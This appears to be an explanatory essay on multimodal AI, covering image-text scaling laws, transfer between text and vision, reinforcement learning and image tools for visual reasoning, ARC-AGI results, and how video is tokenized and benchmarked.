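In a mixture of 1 trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, the image share s is 100/1,100, or 0.091. The effective amount of text is 1 trillion × exp(−0.558 × 0.091), or about 950 billion tokens, so adding the images has the same effect as removing about 50 billion tokens of text. The model's effective size is exp(−0.46 × 0.091) = 0.96 times its real size. With exponents of 0.34, the data term rises by 1.7% and the size term by 1.4%, while E stays the same. About 5% more text and 4% more parameters would make up for the images.

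Text data helps a model understand images but hurts its ability to generate them. When Khandelwal and colleagues fitted the two tasks separately, the effect of text was +0.400 on image understanding and −0.716 on image generation. The benefit to understanding is far larger than the harm that image data does to text performance. In the same mixture, the 100 billion image tokens would then count as about 144 billion for understanding and 52 billion for generation.

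Wu and colleagues found that images help text slightly. With one multimodal token for every ten text tokens, their models needed about 5% less text training to reach a given loss on text. Processing the multimodal tokens also takes computing, so total computing was still 4.7% higher than for text alone, and 16.9% higher with three multimodal tokens for every ten text tokens. The effect on text was a few percent in both studies, and their results probably differ because Khandelwal's models also had to learn to generate images. The words on Wu's illustrated web pages may have helped as well.

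These laws count tokens but do not account for which picture belongs to which text. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) varied the pairing while keeping the amount of data fixed. In one experiment, a network received a picture of four digits and a recording of four spoken digits. One task was to add the fourth digit from each and give the last digit of the sum. Neither input alone provides any information about the answer, and no amount of unpaired data reduced the error.

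Even with paired data, the network stayed at chance on this task until it had about 2,900 different pairs and had seen about 40,000 in total, counting repeats. With ten passes over the data, it therefore needed 4,000 different pairs. The sceptics are right, then, that unpaired data can't teach a model what depends on both kinds of input. But these networks were tiny, and the web has billions of captioned pictures, so a shortage of pairs probably isn't holding back ordinary image-text models. It could matter more for rarer combinations, such as touch and video.

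### Do pictures improve reasoning in text?

Wu and colleagues nearly ran the controlled experiment needed to settle the 2023 argument. They trained every model on the same 250 billion text tokens, added between 0 and 75 billion multimodal tokens, and tested the models on text alone. Training on images used extra computing, so it didn't reduce the training on text. The scores below are for the largest models, which use 3 billion parameters per token.

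| Text-only test (%) | No images | +25 billion | +50 billion | +75 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tests | 44.8 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 46.0 |
| SpatialEval (mazes and maps in words) | 36.0 | 39.3 | 38.0 | 41.4 |
| MBPP+ (short programs) | 48.7 | 54.0 | 51.9 | 54.2 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 48.8 | 50.5 | 53.9 | 52.4 |
| BBH (hard reasoning) | 45.0 | 43.6 | 45.4 | 40.8 |

The average rose by 1.3 points. Wu and colleagues emphasize the gain on SpatialEval, which would be expected if pictures teach a model about space. The gap was marginal in the smallest models and wider in the large ones. But programming, which has no obvious connection to pictures, improved just as much. The scores are also noisy. SpatialEval and BBH each fell by almost 3 points between the last two checkpoints of the run with the most images. A spatial benefit of a few points seems likely, and the other changes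 could be chance or the effect of more training.

There is also evidence from inside the models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, looked for a part of the internal representation that image training had shaped. They took the average vector for text tokens and the average for image tokens, and let v be the direction from one to the other, scaled to length 1. While the model answered questions in plain text, they removed this direction from each internal vector h:

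h ← h − (h·v)v

In Chameleon-7B, a native multimodal model from Meta, removing a particular direction at one early layer cut accuracy on an instruction-following task by 27.6 points and raised accuracy on true-or-false logic by 5.6 points. Removing any of 101 random directions instead had no comparable effect. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model of matching design, lowered accuracy on the instruction-following task by only 2 points.

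Chameleon uses something related to vision when it works out a route in words. This is the best evidence for the essay's "circuits", but it doesn't show that training on images made Chameleon better at navigating. A model can do badly when it loses something it relies on, even though a model that never had it may do just as well. Zhang and colleagues also found that the text-only versions of Qwen already depended on a similar direction, so image training strengthened a structure that Qwen had already learned from text.

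Raw video has so far helped less with text. *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* trained Qwen3-1.7B on video before fine-tuning it on images, which raised its scores on video tests by 2.9 points on average. Text reasoning still declined after the fine-tuning, but by less than without the video training. GSM8K scores fell by 18.6 points instead of 23.5, and BBH scores by 9.5 instead of 15.0.

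*What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) examines the effects of reinforcement learning on picture problems. It compares how models perform when the same problems are presented as diagrams and as written descriptions with the same information. The training mainly improved perception in models that had already had good fine-tuning on text, while models without it improved modestly on both versions.

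### What text teaches about pictures

Transfer from text to pictures is easier to find. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models that had never seen an image wrote code to draw scenes. Vision systems trained on those drawings could handle real photos. The language models must have learned a good deal about shapes and layouts from text.

To find out which kinds of text help models learn this, Han and colleagues trained 16 language models with 3 billion parameters each. They trained each model on 30 billion tokens from a single source, such as code, law, food or literature, and then added vision with the same late-fusion method. The models that did best on tests of counting and spatial relations, all scoring above 42%, were trained on text rich in either reasoning (code, mathematics, academic papers) or description (arts, food).

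Adding a little visual description to the mixture helped, but adding more soon stopped helping. Reasoning text kept improving the results until it made up about 75% of the mixture. Swapping in two other image encoders hardly changed the benefit on reasoning tasks. On tasks that mainly need perception, the results depended on the encoder, and removing the perception examples from fine-tuning hurt most.

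The gains were modest. Averaged over 16 visual benchmarks, a model trained on a mixture with 60% reasoning text and 15% visual text scored 32.7%, while one trained with 50% reasoning text and 5% visual text scored 30.7%. In a more practical set of mixtures, shifting towards code, mathematics and academic text raised the visual average from 32.4% to 33.3% and lowered text accuracy from 53.0% to 52.7%. Most of these runs used a single random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a percentage point mean little.

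Han and colleagues show that a model can answer some visual test questions from the wording alone, so a model that reasons better in text may score higher simply by guessing better. Still, Khandelwal's positive coefficient agrees with the test results, and it is based on prediction loss rather than test scores.

If text carries this much about the visible world, LeCun's objection understates what language can teach. It is more persuasive for details that people don't write about. For example, a model can't learn from more text where the handle is on the particular mug in a photo.

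### How much image and video data there is

A large stock of pictures and video would matter most if developers were running out of text. Public datasets are only part of what exists, but they show roughly how the amount of image data compares with text. Shukor and colleagues drew on a collection of about 3 billion captioned images and 6.6 trillion text tokens. They resize each image to 224×224 pixels and divide it into 14-pixel patches, which gives 256 tokens per image. The images therefore total about 770 billion tokens, less than an eighth of the text.

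This ratio depends heavily on resolution. At 448×448 pixels, the same pictures would yield 3 trillion tokens without adding a single new scene.

Video produces far more tokens than a transcript of its speech. At one frame per second and 576 tokens per frame, an hour of video comes to about 2.1 million tokens. Someone speaking throughout that hour would say perhaps 9,000 words, or about 12,000 text tokens. A million hours of video would yield about 2 trillion tokens at one frame per second and 52 trillion at 25 frames per second.

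Video probably contains far less usable information than raw data. An hour-long lecture filmed by a fixed camera and sampled at one frame per second yields 3,600 nearly identical frames, which differ mostly in the position of the lecturer's arms. Many details that do vary in video, such as the exact pattern of leaves on a tree, are impossible to predict and useless for other tasks. A model that must predict every image token uses part of its capacity on them.

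Converting images to tokens also discards a lot of information. Aghajanyan and colleagues turned each image into 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192. Each token holds at most 13 bits, so an image comes to about 1.7 kilobytes. Before conversion, a 256×256 colour image consists of 196,608 numbers, or about 197 kilobytes.

Repeating the pictures is a poor substitute for new ones. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that r passes over the same data are worth

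φ(r) = 1 + R[1 − exp(−(r − 1)/R)]

passes over fresh data. For images R is 1.00, so two passes are worth 1.63, three are worth 1.86, and no number of passes is worth more than 2. Earlier work found that text tolerates about four passes with little loss. Part of the difference may be due to the mixture-of-experts design, which seems to memorize repeated data more readily. Neighbouring video frames aren't exact copies, of course, and the small changes between them are exactly what shows the gears turning. But if they behave even roughly like repeats, trillions of video tokens could be worth only billions of fresh ones.

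Khandelwal and colleagues also give the example of a developer with 15 trillion text tokens, 1 trillion image tokens, 500 billion audio tokens and a training budget of 15 trillion tokens. If all three modalities matter equally, their law gives a mix of 9.7 trillion text tokens, 2.6 passes over the images and 5.3 passes over the audio. The developer would therefore repeat images and audio while leaving about a third of the text unused. A developer who cared mainly about text would use far fewer images.

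Companies have also used far more computing to train language models than to train models for vision alone. According to Epoch AI, the largest vision and language models used similar amounts before 2020. In 2014, for example, the image classifier VGG16 took 1.2×10¹⁹ operations to train and a Google translation model took 5.6×10¹⁹. Language models then grew much larger, with GPT-3 using 3.1×10²³ operations in 2020 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B using 3.8×10²⁵ in 2024. Standalone vision models never matched them, and the largest models now process images as well as text. One likely reason is that models learn more from a token of text than from a token of image, but chatbots were also easier to sell than image classifiers.

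### The 2023 argument three years on

The essay was largely right that late fusion lets a model process images but can make its reasoning worse, and it was right that the big laboratories would move towards native training. Its central prediction has held up less well, because the circuits that native training builds haven't turned out to be general. In controlled experiments, native training improves spatial reasoning in text by a few points and leaves most other text abilities about the same. LeCun's gap is therefore partly real, and image data closes some of it.

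The reply about scaffolding is better supported, because reasoning tokens and tools brought large gains in the same years and neither depends on what a model learned from pictures. But improvements in text reasoning also helped models deal with images, to an extent the reply didn't account for. Part of the progress on visual tests since 2023 may therefore come from code and mathematics.

The main reason for caution is that these experiments were small. Wu's largest run took about 6×10²¹ operations, less than a six-thousandth of the computing used to train Llama 3.1-405B. The spatial benefit grew with model size in those experiments, and Zhang and colleagues found that in a model with 32 billion parameters, the vision-related direction also mattered for keeping track of which object has which colour. Transfer could therefore be considerably larger in the leading models of 2026. To measure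 it, a company would have to train an otherwise identical text-only version of one of them, which would cost nearly as much as the original.

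## Reasoning about images: longer thinking, image tools and drawing

Reasoning tokens and outside tools brought large gains on text tasks after 2023, and developers soon applied both to images. Suppose someone photographs the map at a park entrance and asks for the shortest step-free route to the café. After processing the photo, a model can write out that the entrance is at the bottom left, the path forks at the pond, and the left branch has steps. It can also run a program that crops and enlarges the area around the pond and measures both branches. Or it can draw a route on a copy of the map and check whether the line crosses any steps.

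### Writing about the picture

A model that reasons about the map only in text processes the image once. The image tokens stay in the sequence while it writes, so in principle it can check a claim such as "the left branch has steps" against the picture at any time.

Companies train models to reason like this with reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. One common method, GRPO, works as follows:

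1. The model receives an image and a question and writes a group of separate answers, each with its own reasoning.
2. A program compares each final answer with the answer key and gives a reward r of 1 or 0. Many developers add a small reward for using the right format.
3. The program works out how far each reward lies above or below the group's average: A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation).
4. Training makes every token of an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

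A model might be asked how much sales rose in a bar chart that shows 40 one year and 55 the next. If two of its eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answers get an advantage of A = 1.73 and the wrong ones get A = −0.58. One of the right answers may have misread the bars as 45 and 60, and training reinforces both misreadings because they cancel out in the subtraction. One of the wrong answers may have read the bars correctly but subtracted badly, and training makes its correct readings less likely.

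*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a key limitation of the method, which is that a single reward at the end credits every step equally. Over thousands of questions, correct readings should still earn more reward than misreadings, but the signal is weak. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) finds that the reward for the final answer is tied more closely to good reasoning than to good perception. If all eight answers fail because of the same misreading, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

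In *Perception or Reasoning?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated where this kind of training helps by running two tests on the questions that four models got wrong across 17 benchmarks. In the first, a stronger model described the image without knowing the question, and the original model tried again with that description. If the new answer was correct, better perception could have fixed the error. In the second, the original model described the image and the stronger model did the reasoning. If that answer was correct, better reasoning could have fixed the error, provided the stronger model could also solve the question from the image itself.

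Reinforcement learning brought larger gains on benchmarks where more of the fixable errors called for better reasoning rather than better perception. Yang and colleagues present this as a trend across benchmarks and don't claim that it predicts the gain on any single task. They also found that a benchmark's name doesn't reliably indicate what limits a model's performance. On MathVista, a set of mathematical problems with figures, better perception would have fixed more errors than better reasoning for all four models.

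Direct counts of errors also suggest that reinforcement learning does little to improve perception. *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) reports that perception errors were almost as frequent after ordinary reinforcement learning as before. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on geometry problems did not significantly change perception on 50 MathVista problems, too few to detect a small improvement. In another experiment it cites, a model's mathematics scores rose with training, but its score on a segmentation test fell below that of the untrained version.

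One remedy is to reward perception separately. *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning* gives the model a checklist of questions about what the image shows, and blocks the training step for reasoning if the model gets the checklist wrong. Yang and colleagues instead take the best answer in each group, record which parts of the image the model attended to when producing it, and train the weaker answers towards the same pattern. This improved results for two sizes of model on seven benchmarks. It should help most when the model attended to the right place for at least one answer in the group.

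### When the first reading is wrong

In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) tested whether models use the image to correct a false statement in their own reasoning. They began the model's reasoning with one false sentence, such as one giving the wrong colour for a cap, and let the model continue. They tested ten open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on 1,000 questions about everyday scenes, 1,000 about charts and 1,000 about mathematics problems turned into images. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly both on its own and after a true sentence. The table shows averages over the ten models.

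| Result (%) | Everyday scenes | Charts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after a neutral sentence | 94.3 | 96.0 | 93.6 |
| Correct after a false sentence | 49.8 | 69.1 | 77.6 |
| Gave the answer implied by the false sentence | 46.0 | 19.8 | 14.3 |

Models checked text much more reliably than images. They recovered from the false sentence 86% of the time when a written description replaced the everyday scene, compared with 50% for the image. Models also differed widely, with Gemma-4-26B recovering on 84% of the everyday scenes and ERNIE-4.5-VL on 16%. Recovery was only 47.5% even on questions where the model, without the false sentence, gave the right answer a probability above 0.99, so uncertainty about the picture doesn't explain the failures.

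The models that accepted the false sentence still attended to the right object but hardly ever flagged the sentence as doubtful. Forcing more attention onto the image therefore didn't help, and prompting them to check made them reject true sentences as well. Fine-tuning on examples of successful recovery worked, and it also helped with false statements worded differently.

The 50% does not measure errors in ordinary use, because a model seldom writes a false sentence about something it perceives with near certainty. Real misreadings happen mostly where perception is weak, which also leaves the model with less visual information to correct them. The experiment does show that a model can fail to use an image that is still available to it.

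On a question from *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean-language test covering many subjects, two versions of Qwen3-VL-32B misread a fault tree, a diagram of how small failures combine into a big one. Both mistook an AND gate, which needs all its inputs, for an OR gate, which needs only one. The version without long reasoning corrected the mistake, while the reasoning version based its whole derivation on it. This is a single example, and the two versions scored about the same on most types of image.

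Longer reasoning can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) interrupted models at different points in their reasoning and asked for an answer. Accuracy rose at first, then fell. In 32.35% of the cases where a model ended with a perception error, it would have answered correctly at some earlier point. This figure overstates what stopping early could achieve, because it relies on choosing the stopping point with hindsight and an early guess can be right by luck. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) sorts such reversals into three groups, one of which covers cases where the model misread or invented visual details as it reasoned.

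### Cropping, zooming and measuring

Language models were already using tools to work on images in 2023. That year, ViperGPT had a language model write a short Python program for each question, and the program called separate vision systems to find objects or read text. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could crop, enlarge or rotate an image as part of its own reasoning, then continue reasoning from the result.

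The model writes a command, for example to crop and enlarge a rectangle of the image, and a program runs it on the original file. The vision encoder then turns the result into new image tokens, which go at the end of the sequence. The model continues reasoning and can issue another command.

Cropping from the original file recovers detail lost when the system shrinks an image. If it shrinks a photo from 4,032 to 1,344 pixels wide, a sign 126 pixels across becomes 42 pixels across. With 14-pixel patches, the sign then covers about 3×3 = 9 patches, compared with 9×9 = 81 in a full-size crop from the original. Enlarging can help even when no pixels have been lost, because it spreads the same pixels over more patches and the encoder then represents them with more vectors.

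Scale Labs' *VisualToolBench (VTB)* tests models on problems that they can solve only by cropping, editing or enhancing the image. It distinguishes "thinking with images" from thinking about them. The distinction is fair, although the model still reasons in text between crops.

Looking at an image again doesn't help if the model can't interpret what it sees. In a failed example from *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026), a model went back to the image and repeated its original mistake. The researchers attribute such failures to the underlying model's weak perception and lack of subject knowledge, and recommend improving the vision encoder rather than adding more elaborate reasoning.

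### Scientific images in VIALS-AA

The most useful recent test of agents with image tools is VIALS-AA, a set of scientific-image tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon led GPT-6 Astra on it by 64% to 63%. Artificial Analysis counts a task as solved only if all three attempts succeed, reasoning that scientists can't rely on a result that changes from run to run.

The strict rule matters more for lower-ranked models. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Astra each solved around three quarters of the tasks at least once, but Kimi's score was only 45%. It gave both right and wrong answers on about 30% of the tasks, compared with about 12% for Astra, so a laboratory would have to check far more of Kimi's work.

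Inspecting an image more didn't reliably produce better answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 called tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60% to Sol's 59%. One task that shows why asks for the mass range of spot number 22 on a gel, in which proteins of different mass have travelled different distances. The correct answer is 40 to 50 kilodaltons (a unit of molecular mass).

GPT-6 Astra opened the picture, enlarged it fourfold and answered correctly after six turns, without measuring anything. Sonnet took 18 turns. It located the reference bands, whose masses are printed beside the gel, and used them to calculate the mass at any height between them. This put the faint spot at about 48.7 kilodaltons and the printed label "22", 13 pixels higher, at about 53.

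Grok 4.7 took 27 turns, viewed images 20 times, drew grids and guide lines, and answered 50 to 70. Its measurements were fine, but it apparently mistook the position of the label and its arrow for the position of the spot.

Extra work also costs money. The cost per task ranged from $0.02 for GPT-6 Luna to $1.77 for Grok 4.7. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.06, about a thirtieth as much as Claude Opus 5.5, but scored only two points lower.

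Artificial Analysis also considers models without native vision, which can't process images directly but can run code on the image file. A program can print the brightness of every pixel down one column of the gel, and the dark bands appear as dips in the list of numbers. This should be enough to find the height of a band. It would help much less with recognizing a type of cell, unless the program could call a separate vision system.

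### ARC-AGI, where pictures become numbers

Code that converts an image of a gel into numbers discards much of the information in it, but some visual puzzles can be written as text without losing any. The best known are those of ARC-AGI. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. The grids have at most 30×30 cells and ten colours, so a list of up to 900 digits describes one completely.

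Nearly all published evaluations give models ARC puzzles as digits, as Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) uses the same encoding in its solver's text prompts. A high score on these puzzles is therefore evidence of reasoning, but usually not of vision.

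Beger and colleagues measured the difference with ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles in the same format. At medium effort and without tools, OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of them as digits and 5.6% as images. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 66.0% to 4.2% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 60.2% to 5.2%. People, who saw images, solved 73.0%.

The scores understated the models' reasoning when the puzzles were given as images. An answer counts only if every cell is right, and the models often got even the size of the grid wrong, but many of the rules they wrote were the intended ones. When the puzzles were given as digits, the scores overstated the models' reasoning. In one puzzle that required removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini wrote a rule that sorted shapes by size and then by the number that stood for their colour. The rule fitted the examples, but a person looking at coloured squares would be unlikely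 to come up with it.

Images can be the better format for part of a task. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) had models infer a rule from either images or digits, then apply it to digits in both cases. Inferring the rule from images raised accuracy by 3.2% on average. Digits worked better for applying the rule cell by cell.

By late 2026 the leading models had almost nothing left to gain on the first version. These are some of the results that ARC Prize, the organization behind the tests, lists for 2026:

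| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.16 |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.09 |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.00 |

The columns don't all measure the same thing. The ARC-AGI-1 score is the share of puzzles solved within two attempts, and the ARC-AGI-2 score is presumably similar. Ten entries on ARC Prize's list share the top ARC-AGI-1 score of 98.5%, so that test is saturated.

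ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. *VISTA* (He, 2026) calls the benchmark's score "Relative Human Action Efficiency", which compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take. A model can score 30% because it uses more actions than people do or because it doesn't finish games. The score rose from 7.78% with GPT-5.6 to 99.95% with GPT-6, less than eight weeks later.

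He built a visual harness, a program around the model that shows it the game as images and stores every past image unchanged. The model can retrieve old images and rearrange them as it reasons. With this harness, Claude Opus 5's score on the 25 public games rose from 40.68 to 100, and it needed 57.4% fewer actions than people playing for the first time. The score must be capped at 100, since needing so few actions would otherwise have put it well above that.

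This is the largest gain from any image tool described here. The harness also improved the model's memory, so the gain doesn't show whether images work better than digits. GPT-6 had scored 99.95% on ARC Prize's list a month earlier without VISTA.

### Drawing as a step in reasoning

Some intermediate steps are hard to put into words. Describing the position of every tooth on three interlocking gears after a quarter turn would take a paragraph, but a sketch shows it at once. In *Perception, Reason, Think, and Plan*, a survey of more than 540 publications, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that reasoning in language alone often works poorly on such problems. They propose models that take input, reason and generate output in all modalities within one network.

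Engineers can build such a unified model in at least two ways. One is to represent pictures as discrete tokens, as Meta's Chameleon does. The model can then write image tokens in the middle of its reasoning and attend to them afterwards, and a decoder can turn them into pixels if someone needs to see the drawing. Another is to have the language model send vectors to a separate diffusion generator, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture. The vision encoder then reads the picture back in.

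Drawing uses many tokens. One of the tokenizers in the training experiments uses 1,024 tokens per picture, so ten sketches would take about 10,000 tokens, while a sentence takes perhaps 20. *Latent Visual Reasoning* (2025) avoids drawing by training the model to reason directly in the vectors that represent images, but a person can't look at the intermediate step to see whether it is right.

A drawing also helps only if the model reads it as intended. In *A Heart Means Recursion*, a Google DeepMind study, Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that models could draw abstract concepts and stories creatively but sometimes misinterpreted their own pictures.

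The title refers to an odder finding, that showing a model a red heart alongside a simple coding problem could steer it towards a recursive solution, in which a function calls itself. The models' explanations of what the symbols meant didn't match this behaviour. The problem may be milder with a sketch of gears, which leaves less room for interpretation than a drawing of a story. But a drawing could still influence later steps in ways that the written reasoning doesn't reveal.

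Video generators take drawing furthest, and could in principle run the gear simulation that a reader of the 2023 essay suggested. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a generator could solve visual problems by itself and zero-shot, meaning without training or examples for the task. They gave Google's Veo 3 a picture of a maze and asked for a video of a dot moving to the exit. Each frame continues from the ones before, so the frames serve as intermediate steps, like the steps a language model writes out.

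Veo 3 solved 78% of 5×5 mazes in at least one of ten videos, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. That is fast progress, but allowing ten tries makes the model look more reliable than it is. If all the mazes were equally hard, a success rate of only 14% per video would produce the 78% result, since 1 − 0.86¹⁰ = 0.78. A program can easily pick out a maze video in which the dot never crosses a wall, but for gears, something would have to judge which of ten plausible videos had the physics right, which is close to the original problem.

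### Elorian and reasoning with images

The start-up Elorian, which released its first model, Glimpse, on 16 October 2026, has made the strongest commercial claim for visual reasoning. It argues that other models look at an image once and then reason in text, whereas Glimpse keeps working with the image. Its chief executive, Andrew Dai, gives the example that people can assemble furniture from IKEA diagrams but AI models can't (林, 2026, *Elorian AI 推首款模型 Glimpse AI 圖像推理突破僅理解限制*).

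In the usual design, a multimodal model can still draw on the image vectors while it writes. Fast Company Middle East gets this design wrong when it says that models such as Gemini turn a picture into a detailed description in words and reason about the words.

Elorian's idea does have some support. Yang and colleagues had models describe an image before seeing the question, then answer from that description instead of the image. Average accuracy was only 0.1 to 3.4 points lower than when the models answered from the image. Either the models used little visual information that they couldn't put into words, or the benchmarks seldom required it. Elorian's idea depends on the first explanation being at least partly true.

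Glimpse's "visual scratch space" lets the model return to the source image, crop details and run code on them. By that description, it is closer to image tools than to drawing. The basic method isn't new, since 林 notes that OpenAI added similar cropping and zooming to its o-series in 2025, but Elorian may train the model to use the tools better.

The evidence comes from Elorian's own evaluations. Glimpse beat GPT-6 Astra on reasoning about scientific charts and captioning short videos, and gen-ai.news' *Elorian's first AI model wants to reason with images* (2026) describes its wider results as competitive rather than dominant. If they hold up, these results would be impressive for a model trained on a few hundred graphics processors, but showing that the scratch space was responsible would require comparing the same model with and without it. VIALS-AA would be a good independent check, but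 its launch results don't cover Elorian.

### More thought or better tools

Beger and colleagues ran o3 on the same puzzles at two levels of reasoning effort, with and without Python, so the effects of longer thinking and of tools can be compared directly.

| o3 on ConceptARC (% solved) | Low effort | Medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 68.3 | 77.1 |
| Digits, with Python | 67.9 | 75.6 |
| Images | 6.7 | 5.6 |
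| Images, with Python | 18.1 | 29.2 |

Without Python, raising o3's reasoning effort from low to medium added almost nine points when the grid was given as digits and nothing when it was given as an image. Access to Python barely changed the score on digits but raised the score on images by 11 points at low effort and 24 at medium effort. Beger and colleagues saw the model use most of its extra effort to run more code, often with computer vision libraries that helped it work out the grid. Python still closed only a third of the gap between images and digits at medium effort.

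Image tools have improved models' perception more than longer thinking has, and He's result with Claude Opus 5 supports this. Longer thinking helps once the model has read the picture correctly. Drawing has not yet produced a comparable gain in a general model, and it will remain risky as long as models misread the pictures they draw.

Tools may become less important as vision improves. Artificial Analysis found that more intelligent models tend to call fewer of them, and Astra needed only one enlargement to read the gel. Even with tools, a model has to judge for itself what to measure, and Grok got this wrong after 20 views of the same image.

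## Video and sound

An hour of film at 25 frames per second contains 90,000 frames, far more than a language model can process at once. Engineers therefore have to pick a sample of frames, compress each one and record when it occurred.

### Turning footage into tokens

By default, according to Google's *Video understanding*, Gemini takes one frame per second and puts all the frames into its context window, the stretch of tokens that a model can process at once. *How does Gemini process videos?* quotes an earlier version of Google's documentation, which gives 258 tokens for each frame and 32 for each second of sound. At that rate, an hour of frames takes

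258 × 3,600 = 928,800 tokens

and the sound takes another 115,200. The total of 1,044,000 almost exactly fills a window of 1,048,576 tokens. A frame's vectors don't show when it occurred, so Google's software also adds a time stamp every second, which lets users ask about a moment such as 12:40. With the time stamps, slightly less than an hour fits.

The number of tokens needed for video has since fallen by almost three quarters. On Google's developer forum, *Best practices for video pre-processing (resolution) with media_resolution parameter in Gemini 3.0* gives a cap of 70 tokens per frame at low and medium resolution, or 252,000 tokens for the frames in an hour of video. APIYI, which resells access to AI models, confirms the rate for a current model in *Video understanding*. It measured about 713 tokens for a ten-second clip with Gemini 3.8 Flash in October 2026.

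Using fewer tokens per frame loses detail. If 70 tokens divide a 1,920×1,080 frame evenly, each represents a square about 172 pixels wide, which can contain a whole face or several lines of small print.

Using fewer tokens can also improve a model's answers. In *More Images, More Problems?* (2026), Das, Bulat and colleagues had open models count objects across a set of images. Accuracy rose when they averaged neighbouring image tokens, making the sequence four to eight times shorter. Reducing the detail in the images without shortening the sequence brought no such gain, so the length seems to have been the problem. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle long sequences better.

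Another way to shorten the sequence is to replace old frames with notes, though these help only if they contain what the user later asks about. The system in *See, Remember, Explore* (2026) regularly summarizes the scenes so far in a short text, which raised its score on spatial questions from 58.1 to 60.9. Without such a memory, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B took 2.0 seconds to answer with 8 frames and 8.6 seconds with 128.

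### What falls between the frames

When video is sampled at one frame per second, an event that lasts a fifth of a second has a 20% chance of appearing in a frame. Even if it does, a single frame can't show which way something was moving.

Sampling one frame per second can also hide repeated movements. If someone skips rope at exactly two jumps per second, the rope is in the same position in every frame and seems not to move. In general, this rate is enough to follow a cycle only if the cycle takes more than two seconds. Google's earlier documentation warned about fast action and suggested slowing the clip down. Playing it at quarter speed gives four frames for each original second, at four times the cost.

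Google now offers an "agentic" mode in some of its smaller Gemini models. The model can inspect the transcript first, then load selected parts of the video at a higher frame rate or resolution. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens* lists split-second changes, rapid motion and counting repeated movements among the mode's uses. Google reports that the mode uses up to 88% fewer tokens on long videos and improves quality by about 7%. With the full 88% reduction, an hour of frames would take about 30,000 tokens.

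This is the video version of cropping and zooming, and it has the same weakness, since the model must first identify which part to examine. A transcript can help it find the main argument of a lecture, but not a bird that silently crosses the frame.

### From Video-MME to its successor

Video-MME became the standard video test after its release in 2024. It has 2,700 multiple-choice questions about 900 videos, which range in length from under two minutes to an hour. Models can answer from the frames alone or also use subtitles and sound, according to Epoch AI's *Video-MME*.

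Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 75.0% in 2024. In 2026, ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1* reported 89.2% for the company's own model and 87.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. If the scores used the same subtitle setting, the ByteDance model's error rate is less than half that of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

A good score on Video-MME doesn't require much understanding of video. In *Cambrian-S*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a model captions of 32 frames instead of the frames, and it still scored more than 20 points above chance.

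TOMATO is better evidence of progress because its questions are about motion, such as which way an object is turning. GPT-4o scored 37.7% on it, while Seed2.1 Pro scored 79.5% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 71.9%. Humans score about 95%, so models have closed most of the gap with people in roughly two years.

*Video-MME-v2* (2026) is a harder successor to Video-MME, with 800 videos, most of them from 2025 or later. Its 3,200 questions have eight options each, and its creators removed questions that Gemini 3 Pro could answer without the video. The questions come in groups of four. In one example, the model has to count the players in one frame, the kinds of action in a short clip, the repetitions of one action across clips, and the segments in the whole video.

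A model that gets N of these four questions right scores (N/4)², so two right answers earn 25% instead of 50%. In other groups, the questions form a chain of reasoning, and correct answers after the first mistake earn no credit.

People scored 90.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, 49.4. In plain accuracy the gap is smaller, at 94.9% to 66.1%. *Video-MME-v2* takes the low group scores as a sign that models are inconsistent, but they are about what one would expect from accuracy alone. If a model gets each question right with probability p, independently of the others, its average score on groups like the counting example is

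p² + p(1 − p)/4

With Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy of 66.1%, the formula gives 49.3, and the model's actual score on such groups was 50.8. For GPT-5, the formula gives 37.1 and the actual score was 37.4.

The comparison between models is also uneven because Gemini received one frame per second, while GPT-5 received 50 frames per video, or about one every 12 seconds. Increasing the number of frames from 64 to 512 raised the largest Qwen3.5 model's score from 30.6 to 39.1, but the score of a smaller version with 122 billion parameters fell from 26.7 to 25.1.

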